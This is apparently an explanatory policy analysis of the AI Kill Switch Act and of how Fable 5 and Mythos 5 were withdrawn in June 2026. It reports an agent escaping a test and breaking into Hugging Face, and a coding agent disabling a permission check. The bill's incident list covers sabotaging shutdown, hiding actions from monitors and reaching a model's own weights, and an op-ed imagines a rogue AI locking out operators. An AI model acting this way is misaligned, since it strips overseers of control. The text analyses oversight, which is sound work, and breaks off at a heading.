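# Could frontier AI models be shut down as the AI Kill Switch Act requires?

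## What the bill requires and how a frontier model runs

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is a US House bill that would require the largest artificial intelligence companies to be able to stop their most powerful models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The bill concerns frontier models, today's most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A frontier model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that a company produces through training. Inference means running the trained model to produce text or actions. A growing share of inference goes into agents, which are models that run in a loop with tools to carry out tasks over many steps.

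*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) gives two events as the sponsors' reason for the bill. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on two new models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew the models from all customers. In July an agent running on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

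In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. The legislation tracker PRIA, on its page *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), lists ten Democratic and two Republican cosponsors and no vote so far. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The new House would be friendlier, with a Democratic majority in which Lieu takes the fourth-ranking post. President Trump's response is harder to predict. According to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026), he promised before the election to refuse Democrat-led legislation, but AI is among the few subjects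 with support in both parties.

A separate Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act from the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, would let only the companies decide whether to use the switch, whereas H.R. 9917 would also give DHS that power. Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's bill on 16 September, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Hardly any doctors would have to do so under H.R. 9917, because of its size tests.

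The wording below comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a full draft that Lieu's office published, stamped 13 July, ten days before the bill. The draft has the same long title as the official record of H.R. 9917 as introduced, and the same thresholds, deadlines and fines as PRIA's summary of the introduced bill. It also contains, word for word, the phrase on structured testing that Broadband Breakfast quotes from the introduced bill. None of this suggests a change of substance between the draft and the bill.

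### The duties in the text

The bill would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Within 90 days of enactment, and then every year, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue a rule through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The rule would bind each "covered entity", meaning a company that operates a covered technology (or a system that incorporates it), offers that technology to third parties through a programming interface or hosted service, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A "covered technology" is an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Companies that operate or offer such a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

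Each covered entity would have to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop inference of the covered technology;
- terminate user access to it;
- suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as risky, whether the risk is a covered incident, a breach of law or a breach of the terms of service;
- shut the technology down.

It would also have to report any covered incident to the Secretary within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

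These duties all apply to finished models, and none mentions halting a training run. In an August interview with CNBC, which his office republished as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu said the bill does not affect how companies build their models and applies "after you complete your model".

The bill doesn't define "shut down". Because the term appears in the same list as stopping inference, a court would presumably take it to mean something more. It could mean unloading the model from every machine, ending the company's own use as well as its customers', or withdrawing the model for good. It can hardly mean deletion, at least after an emergency order, since the company must then preserve the weights. The most workable reading is a full shutdown, in which the company ends all inference of the model on every machine it can reach and keeps the weights.

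The draft also sets no time limit for the shutdown itself, though it does set deadlines for paperwork, such as 15 days for the incident report and 48 hours for a petition against an order. The closest it comes is the phrase "as soon as practicable", which on a close reading applies only to preserving records, notifying users and confirming to the Secretary that the company has carried out the order. The Secretary could presumably write a deadline into the order, but a company has to design for a deadline in advance. The difference between ten minutes and ten hours is large for a fleet of agents, since a thousand agents that each issue a command every ten seconds issue 360,000 commands in an hour.

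A company would have to "maintain" the shutdown capability, but the draft does not require it to rehearse a shutdown or show before an emergency that the capability works. The required audit comes after an order, when the Secretary checks the company's confirmation through telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. DHS would have subpoena and investigation powers that it might use earlier, and CISA could write a drill into its rule, but the draft requires neither step.

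The order of the deadlines is awkward too. The binding rule is due after 90 days, but CISA's voluntary technical standards for shutting a model down are due after 180. So companies could spend three months under a legal duty before the government published its view of how to meet it.

### Throttling, and what an emergency order needs

The sponsors describe the bill as a duty to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. Throttling means reducing how fast, for whom or on how much hardware a model runs, without stopping it. The draft does not contain that duty. Throttling appears one level down, in a list of things that the Secretary "shall consider" when writing the rule. The list describes a graduated framework with measures to match the severity of a risk:

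- throttling the inference rate, user access or the allocation of computing power;
- disabling or restricting a capability of the model;
- suspending the model or shutting it down;
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. After considering these factors, the Secretary could lawfully issue a rule that omits throttling.

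Press accounts have mostly followed the sponsors. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* says that developers would maintain the ability to throttle models and that DHS could order throttling. The part about DHS is probably right, because an emergency order may require any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and the list of actions it may include is open-ended. But DHS's power to order actions would then be broader than developers' duty to prepare for them. DHS could order a company to halve a model's inference rate even though no rule had ever required the company to build the means to do so.

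A second and more important gap lies between the sponsors' account and the bill's text. The press release describes orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". In the same release, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises a power to act on a "credible risk" of such harm. In the draft, a credible risk triggers the graduated framework, which the Secretary need only consider. Before issuing an emergency order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident "has occurred". A reported way round a model's safeguards, which set off the June withdrawal, is a risk but is hard to see as an incident.

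What does count as an incident is oddly broad. The event must fall outside red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws) and other structured testing. It must then fit one of these descriptions:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the technology down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the technology that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
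- concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The draft sets a minimum amount of harm only for unintended conduct. Its examples of loss of control include a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, which most people would call an emergency, but also one that alters "operational rules or safety restrictions" without authorisation. A coding agent that switches off a permission check to finish its task arguably fits the second description. The Secretary could probably find grounds for an order in the ordinary misbehaviour of agents, but might have none when facing a grave danger that has not yet materialised.

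Bill Gates has objected to the whole approach. Giella reports his view that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and that lawmakers should make monitoring mandatory instead. His first point concerns escaped copies, but a company may also need a reliable way to stop a model that has not escaped. His second point identifies a gap in the draft. A company must report incidents it becomes aware of, including a model's concealment of its own actions, but it has no duty to monitor for them, so a company that monitors less will have less to report.

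Once the Secretary issues an order, the company has little room to delay. It may petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force while the Secretary considers the petition. The Secretary has five days to decide, and a petition left unanswered counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Penalties run up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company at the $500 million revenue floor takes in about $1.4 million a day. Minor or technical violations that the company corrects within 30 days of discovery do not count.

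### The layers of a running model

Each capability in the list acts on a different part of the system that delivers a model to its users. A model is stored as a set of files, which do nothing until a machine loads and runs them. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. Its developer will normally keep copies in several data centres so that new machines can load them quickly.

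To run the model, servers read the weights into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a common one, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least thirteen of them, or in practice two or more eight-chip servers. Such a group holds one loaded copy of the model, and a company with millions of users runs many copies side by side. Each copy produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually for many users at once, and sits idle when no requests come in. If an engineer ends the process on those chips, the copy stops, even in mid-sentence. A model acting as an agent could interfere only through tools and permissions that it already has or manages to get.

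A scheduler, the software that decides which machines run what, manages the loaded copies. Engineers set the number of copies they want, and the scheduler maintains that number, so when a server fails, it starts a replacement on another one. If an operator kills loaded copies one at a time, the scheduler treats each loss as a fault and launches a new copy. To prevent this, the operator has to set the number of copies to zero and block new launches on every scheduler that can start the model. Research clusters and cloud partners often have their own schedulers.

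Customers' requests reach the loaded copies through a gateway, which checks each request's key and applies rate limits. At the gateway, a company can cut off one customer by revoking a key, or everybody by refusing all requests for one model. A cloud partner that sells the model runs its own gateway with its own keys. The company's researchers may reach the model by an internal route that bypasses the public gateway.

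The last layer is the agent software, which turns the model's output into action. It sends the model a task, reads the reply, carries out any command the reply contains, and sends back the result for the next round. It often runs on the customer's computers. When inference stops, the agent software gets no more replies, so it has no new commands to carry out. Commands it has already launched carry on, so a script keeps deleting files, a rented server keeps running, or a payment goes through. Some agent software switches to another company's model when the first one fails to respond, and the task continues.

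| Capability | Layer it acts on | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | Loaded copies and scheduler | Commands that agents have already launched; agent software that switches to another model |
| Terminate user access | Gateway | Loaded copies; internal use by routes that bypass the gateway |
| Suspend an account, user or pattern of use | Gateway, plus software that classifies traffic | Everyone else's use; the same person under a new account |
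| Shut down (undefined) | Scheduler, loaded copies and gateway, on the fullest reading | Stored weights, which the company must keep after an emergency order |
| Throttle (for the Secretary to consider) | Gateway for request rates, scheduler for hardware | The model itself, more slowly or for fewer users |

Terminating user access is the easiest of these for a company with a single gateway. One change to the gateway's settings can do it in minutes, but every copy of the model stays loaded and the company's own staff can still use it. That may be enough if the model is helping customers do harm. If the model itself is the problem and the company's own agents are running on it, cutting off customers does little, and the company has to stop inference.

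Suspending a pattern of use is harder than revoking an account, which takes one database entry. A pattern, such as a series of requests that together probe a bank's network, may be spread over many accounts, and the company can find it only with software that reads and classifies the traffic. That software misses some dangerous use and flags some harmless use, and the draft sets no standard for its accuracy. The draft does let the Secretary identify the pattern, so a company might have to turn a department's description of dangerous use into a working filter at short notice.

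Having to preserve the weights and telemetry complicates a fast stop. The weights are easy to preserve because they remain in storage after inference ends. Telemetry, the record of what the system did, is harder. Logs of requests and commands may already be on disk, but the working state of each session is in the accelerators' memory and is lost when the process ends. A company that wants both a quick stop and a full record has to write its logs continuously beforehand. The draft does not specify what telemetry includes, so CISA's rule or voluntary standards would have to.

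The company must also confirm that it has carried out the order, and DHS must verify that nothing is left running. Both need an inventory of every place where the model runs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a similar record to let outsiders check that a company has slowed its research. Each company would log every workload in a database, recording the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the user, the model, and whether the work was research, internal inference or inference for customers. An auditor could filter the database for one model and see what was still running. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but they estimate that extra auditing could achieve an error of about 6%. That is tolerable when measuring how much a company has slowed down, but in a shutdown, 6% of a large company's computing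 could hide many loaded copies of the model.

The company or its partners operate the controls at every layer. Under the draft, DHS could issue orders, conduct audits and impose fines, but it could not shut down a model itself. When Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, the German broadcaster DW said that even if it passes, it will rely on the cooperation of private companies. That seems right, but it is probably a tolerable weakness for hosted models (those that customers reach over a network while the developer or a cloud partner runs the machines), because millions of users could see that a company was defying an order.

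### Which models cost enough

These duties apply only if the model passes the $100 million test. Applying that test requires calculating a dollar figure from the chips used and their prices. Earlier rules instead counted operations, the individual additions and multiplications of training. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

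An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak in the number format common in training. A well-run training job gets about 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Training with 10^26 operations therefore takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, training costs about $140 million and the bill covers the model, but at $1 it costs about $70 million and the bill does not. The cutoff is about $1.44 per chip-hour.

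So the same model can be inside or outside the law depending on how the Secretary determines "the prevailing market price of cloud computing". The draft doesn't specify which chip to use, whether the price is for an hour's rental or a three-year contract, or whether it is the price on the day of training or the day of the decision. If it is the day of the decision, a model could drop out of coverage because chips got cheaper, even though the model can do just as much as before. Efficiency matters as much as price. At 6 × 10^14 useful operations a second instead of 4 × 10^14, the $140 million falls to about $93 million.

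These details matter because many frontier models do not use far more than 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes Kaplan as adding that many used "considerably less", and reports a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replies that "most" allows for exceptions among the biggest models. He thinks the Mythos and Fable models may well have used more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 too.

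If the final training of a Claude model took 3 × 10^25 operations, it used about 21 million chip-hours, which would cost $42 million at $2 per chip-hour. The hourly price would have to reach $4.80 for the bill to cover the model. If only the final training counts, the threshold probably covers Anthropic's largest models but leaves out many of the others, including some that were at the frontier when they came out.

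The bill may count more than the final training run. Broadband Breakfast describes the test as the cost of training the system, but the draft's phrase, "developed utilizing a quantity of computing power", is wider. In development, engineers also try out designs on smaller models, abandon runs that go wrong, use existing models to write synthetic training data for new ones, and train small models to imitate large ones, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that pre-training, the first and longest stage, took 90 to 99% of a model's training computing when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act. Developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and later stages of training, which the rules often don't count.

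On the wide reading, the model with the $42 million final run is covered if experiments, failed runs and synthetic data cost one and a half times as much as that run, bringing the total to about $105 million. That is a reasonable assumption. In a hypothetical example from Dean and Larsen, a company under no slowdown uses 66% of all its computing for research and development to make its models more capable.

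The wide reading leaves unclear how to divide costs among models. If an experiment in January improves five models released over the following year, each might carry the whole cost or a fifth of it. It is also unclear whether a small, cheap model distilled from a giant one inherits the giant's $300 million cost. If it does, nearly everything a large developer sells is covered technology, including the models it offers for simple customer-service chats. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish how it allocates its computing. This provides some of the data needed to divide the costs, but it is broken down by activity, not by model.

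The revenue test has a similar ambiguity. A company must have earned $500 million "from such technology" in the preceding calendar year. If the technology is one particular model, a model released in March earned nothing the year before, so its developer has no duties for it until the following January. By then a newer model may have replaced it. If the technology is the company's whole line of models, revenue from earlier models counts, and a new model can be covered from its release. The sponsors surely mean the whole line, but the draft defines the technology as a system with its own development cost, which sounds more like a single model.

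This may matter less for the engineering than it seems, because the same schedulers and gateways usually serve all of a company's models. A developer that builds the controls for its largest model has most of what it needs for the rest. Coverage still matters legally, because under this section DHS could order a company to stop a covered technology but not an uncovered one, however capable.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), written when most developers were far from using 10^26 operations, argues that such thresholds should serve as a first filter to select models for evaluation, and that the evaluations should then inform which safeguards are appropriate. The bill skips the evaluations and imposes obligations based on cost. A fixed dollar threshold also exempts more capable models over time, because $100 million buys more operations each year as chips improve, and better methods let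 developers reach a given level of capability with fewer operations. backslashN drew a more pessimistic conclusion from Anthropic's figures, that most proposals for international agreements that rely on tracking computing power are in trouble. A domestic law has an advantage over a treaty here, since DHS can ask a company directly what its model can do.

The draft lets the department fix much of this. The Secretary must update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology within the first 90 days and every year after, and must consider what the technology can do, among other factors. CISA could specify which kinds of computing count, base the price on the date of training, or add a capability test. Until it does, a company that receives an order could disagree with the department about whether its model is covered, and the order would stay in force during the dispute.

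## Shutting down a hosted model: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Six weeks before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, Anthropic carried out an order close to the kind the bill would authorise. On Friday 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two models that the company had released three days earlier, and that night Anthropic withdrew both from every customer. Fable 5 was the public version. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, had gone only to a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Other shutdowns are unlikely to be much easier, because both models were hosted and the dispute was about what users could do with the model, not the model's own conduct.

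Researchers at Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic and sells its models, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials and the Treasury Secretary on 11 June. The next morning, officials spent hours asking Anthropic to pull the model, without success. According to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government then telephoned at 1 pm and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The Decoder instead starts the 90 minutes at the written order that evening, but Herrera and Nolan, like Axios, put the deadline before the export controls. Anthropic missed the deadline in both versions.

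### How long the shutdown took

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the minute the written directive arrived. The outage tracker IsDown keeps copies of two later notices. Anthropic's is in *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Amazon's notice for Bedrock, the service through which its customers rent models, is in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The best evidence on the switch-off itself is the log of a script that sent Fable the word "hi" about once a minute, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) published in a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's statement.

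| Eastern time, 12 June | UTC | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | 17:00 | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes, by the company source's account |
| 5:21 pm | 21:21 | The written directive arrives |
| 8:50 pm | 00:50, 13 June | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:26 pm | 01:26 | Amazon posts its notice for Bedrock |
| 9:57 pm | 01:57 | Fable still answers Willison's script |
| 9:59 pm | 01:59 | Anthropic's programming interface refuses the script |

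The entries for 8:50 and 9:26 are the times of notices, not of the switch-off. Fable kept answering Willison for more than an hour after Anthropic announced the model's suspension. He lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive. Another user lost access at around 10:05 pm, according to FeedBagel's *US export control directive forces Anthropic to disable Fable 5*. The change therefore probably took several minutes to reach everyone.

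It is hard to say how much of that evening was spent on engineering. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other company officials talked with the administration after learning that export rules were coming, so legal and executive discussions may have taken most of the time. But the engineers also had more than four hours to prepare between the 1 pm call and the directive's arrival. The change at the gateway was probably quick, and deciding to make it probably took longer.

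The four and a half hours between the directive and the cutoff were tolerable for a disputed flaw in a model's safeguards. They would be much less tolerable for a thousand misbehaving agents, which together, at 360,000 commands an hour, would have issued about 1.7 million in that time. Any agent able to read Anthropic's status page would also have had an hour's warning before the cutoff.

### Gateways, cloud partners and open sessions

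Willison received a 404 error, the code a server returns when it cannot find what the client asked for. The message told him to use Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model, and linked to the company's statement. The error looks like it came from a gateway whose operators had removed one name from the list of available models.

Blocking a model by name can leave its weights in use if another product shares them. If the directive had covered only Fable, Anthropic could have complied by blocking requests for Fable at the gateway while still serving the same weights to Mythos customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to search their systems for aliases, routing rules and fallback settings that still pointed to either model. An order under H.R. 9917 would work better if it identified the weights and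 covered every product name under which a company serves them.

Anthropic also had to end access through the other companies that sold the model. Outlook Respawn listed more than a dozen channels for Fable at its release, including Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft Foundry and programming tools such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Devin. Such programming tools normally hold no copy of the model and only forward their users' requests, so Anthropic could cut them off without their makers' help. The three big clouds run their own gateways. Amazon said in its notice that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions, so Amazon had to carry out the final step on Bedrock itself. Google and Microsoft evidently did the same on their platforms, since Anthropic later promised to "re-enable" the model on all three.

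This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the bill's duty to maintain a shutdown capability. If Anthropic has to ask Amazon to stop the model on Bedrock, it has that capability only as long as Amazon agrees. Amazon might itself be a covered entity, if it earns $500 million a year from reselling a covered model. A smaller host would not be, and the developer would have to secure its cooperation by contract. Amazon had first raised the concerns about Fable, so it had good reason to act quickly. A shutdown would be harder to secure from a reluctant host, or from one in a country that objected to the order.

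Sessions already in progress are fairly easy to end because each is a series of separate requests. Once the gateway refuses new requests, only replies already under way remain, and the company can let those finish or stop them. Batch jobs are an exception because they have already passed the gateway and may wait in a queue for hours, so someone has to clear the queue. PixelMind AI, a news aggregator and a fairly weak source, reported that existing Fable sessions returned errors while new ones opened on other Claude models.

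### Whether the model stopped running

Anthropic almost certainly kept running Fable 5 after cutting off its customers. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes more than two weeks of work during the suspension. The company reviewed Amazon's report, compared Fable's results with those of other models, and trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies) to block the reported technique. It found that the classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards. Engineers can test a classifier on saved text, but they need a running model to test the safeguards as a whole.

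The order in which access returned is firmer evidence. On 26 June Commerce allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations, and by 30 June Anthropic had restored it to some of them in the United States. Fable 5 users were still getting errors. The two products share one underlying model, so that model was serving some customers while the public could not use it.

Anthropic announced that it had removed access for all customers, but did not say in either of its statements whether its American employees kept theirs during the suspension. The directive concerned foreigners, so the company could have let Americans keep access. Axios reported that many workers who needed the models were foreign-born and were affected immediately. The 26 June letter, as Tech Policy Press quotes it, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for "Anthropic’s foreign national employees", which suggests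 that they had been without it for two weeks.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned at the time that such a control might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A full shutdown under H.R. 9917 would make this worse. If Anthropic had ended all inference, it could not have tested the new classifier against the model, and that classifier helped get the controls lifted. DHS would have to allow some inference on isolated machines, or let the company restart the model under supervision to repair it.

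The June shutdown tested only one of the bill's capabilities, which the draft calls terminating user access. It was also the only one that outsiders could check. Anyone with an account could test access with a script like Willison's, but an error message doesn't show whether the chips behind the gateway are idle. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that lawmakers have left unclear what a kill switch shuts off, and the June order didn't clarify this.

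### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

The directive restricted exports and transfers of the models rather than ordering a shutdown. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes (2026). Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, so Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to a French engineer in Ohio, just as it did for a company in Paris. The law firm Steptoe wrote that, to keep the models running for everybody, Anthropic would have needed licences covering every foreign national affected.

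The alternative was to keep serving only Americans, but Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An account normally comes with an email address, a means of payment and a rough location, none of which establishes citizenship. Even a passport check would have wrongly excluded lawful permanent residents, whom the export rules, as Rozenshtein describes them, treat like citizens. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that many requests come from another company's software or from an autonomous agent, so Anthropic would also have had to know who was using that software, possibly two or three companies away.

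The penalties also encouraged companies to cut off everyone. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for serving a foreigner without a licence, but there was no penalty for cutting off an American. A company that cannot tell the two apart will therefore cut off both. The fines in H.R. 9917 for failing to carry out an emergency order create the same lopsided incentive.

Anthropic carried out other selective requests from the government without difficulty. Herrera and Nolan report that a few weeks earlier officials had asked the company to end one global telecommunications firm's access to Mythos, and that Anthropic did so quickly, according to a source close to the company. The partial return of Mythos on 26 June was also selective. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce attached a list of permitted organisations to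 its letter. Both instructions named customers, and a gateway already sorts requests by customer. DHS could expect a quick and exact response to an order that lists accounts, organisations or model names. An order based on something the company has never recorded, such as citizenship or a user's intentions, will probably cut off far more people than intended.

The worldwide shutdown may have been deliberate rather than an accident of drafting. If the company source is right about the 1 pm call, officials wanted both models offline from the start and turned to export law after Anthropic refused. Lawyers who have examined that choice of law have raised doubts about it. Harvard Law Review published an essay on whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible but notes that export controls have not traditionally covered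 foreign access to American online software, which is why the House passed a separate bill on remote access in January. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground".

Anthropic obeyed anyway. H.R. 9917 would let the government ask for a shutdown directly, and it would provide for reconsideration and judicial review. It would also require more consultation than took place in June. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the June measure had no interagency review and needed none.

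### What happened downstream

The code-hosting company GitLab had built Fable into its chat assistant within days of the release. GitLab's *Duo* (2026), its record of the incident, describes errors for everyone who selected the model and sustained errors in the services behind the assistant. The errors declined after engineers removed Fable from the product, but users had to choose another model manually. GitLab rated the incident severity 3. The errors started before GitLab had changed anything, so a developer can stop a hosted model without its resellers' help, though it needs their help to limit the disruption to users.

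According to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), Netlify, a web-hosting company with a gateway to several developers' models, posted a notice about failing requests at 08:25 UTC on 13 June. That was nearly six and a half hours after Willison's cutoff. Netlify marked the incident as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before Fable returned. A reviewer at ServeTheHome, a computer hardware site, had a programming project "stopped in its tracks" because Opus was much less accurate at the task.

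These harms were small because Fable was three days old, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available as substitutes. Shutting down a model that had been built into hospital or bank software for a year would do more harm, as would an order covering all of a company's models at once. The damage abroad was more political. Axios reported uncertainty among allies who had been using the models for cyber defence.

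Anthropic announced on 30 June that Commerce had lifted the controls, and it restored public access on its own services the next day, with cloud platforms to follow. The controls ended 18 days after the 12 June directive, and the models returned after 19. Several secondary accounts have the dates wrong. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds the period down to two weeks. Verdict puts the order on a Thursday, although 12 June was a Friday. The most important error was in Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), which first reported that Fable had returned on 18 June with nationality-based controls and later withdrew the claim. Readers of the first version would conclude that Anthropic had built a working nationality filter in six days, but Anthropic never announced one.

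### How hard the capability is to build

Decrypt, a technology news site, wrote that every provider can already cut off a model. Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, took nearly the opposite view in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. She said existing technology does not necessarily have this capability, which she called "costly and burdensome" and not simple to build.

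The June record supports Decrypt's position on access. Although no law had required Anthropic to prepare a switch, the company withdrew a new model from several clouds and a long list of resellers in one evening. To do this, it needed to change its own gateway and get three large partners to change theirs. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) objects that a powerful model runs across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". That is true of the hardware, but Anthropic did not have to shut down the hardware to withdraw access.

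Bhargava reads the bill as calling for a graduated response that goes beyond cutting off access, and the events of June lend her some support. Anthropic took up to two and a half weeks to produce the new classifier, which dealt with a single reported technique. The company conceded that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic may be able to meet the bill's other demands, such as ending inference on every scheduler and proving to DHS that no copy is still running, but nothing it did in June tested this.

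Whether the work is "costly" also depends on the company's revenue. If it takes twenty engineers at $500,000 a year each, it costs $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million floor and a much smaller share for Anthropic or OpenAI. Using the switch would probably cost more in lost sales, especially if the order is vague and the company cuts off everyone to be safe.

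Developers have said little about H.R. 9917. Anthropic's clearest statements come from June, before the bill existed. On the night of the shutdown, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the Commerce directive did not meet that standard. According to Rozenshtein, Amodei had argued in an essay that month for a similar power, with third-party assessment and protection against political favouritism. The bill partly fits that description. It would create a statutory process, but the Secretary would decide, without outside assessment, whether an incident had occurred. In a BBC report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, a speaker named Clark, most likely Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, said that the AI industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal. That may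 be a fair description of the industry's pace, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, after their release.

OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft seem to have taken no public position on the bill, so their views have to be inferred from what they are building. After its July incident, OpenAI told Axios that it was aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". For now, its staff must pause suspicious activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. That is much faster than the June shutdown, but it applies to agents that the company monitors itself, not to a product with millions of users. A company with that goal can hardly object in principle to a shutdown capability.

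Google, Amazon and Microsoft joined Anthropic in drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The proposed scale scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity, but it does not promise a shutdown. The developers seem more willing to build a way to shut down their models than to let others decide when to use it, and under this plan Anthropic would judge the severity itself.

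Some critics think a kill switch would itself be dangerous. The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares it with an encryption chip from 1993 that gave the US government guaranteed access to private communications. Researchers found a flaw in that access mechanism within a year. The piece acknowledges that the analogy is limited because the bill threatens the availability of AI systems, not the secrecy of messages. The comparison is even weaker for hosted models. Anthropic could already turn Fable off, as can any company that runs its own servers, and the bill lets DHS issue orders but does not give it direct access to the systems.

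The criticism does apply to how a company builds the capability. A single control that stops a model on every cloud within a minute would be a valuable target for an attacker with a stolen password, and the faster and more complete the control, the more damage the attacker could do. Requiring two people to approve its use would reduce that risk but delay a shutdown by a few minutes. The CyberScoop piece also predicts that foreign governments will hesitate to rely on American agents that Washington can switch off. They had reason to worry before the bill existed, because Washington used a letter to get American models switched off in June.

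The Washington Examiner op-ed *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it, a scenario it treats as science fiction. The June shutdown does not show whether this could happen, because Anthropic's engineers kept control of their gateway all evening and the model had no part in the dispute.

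## Throttling, disabling capabilities and falling back to an older model

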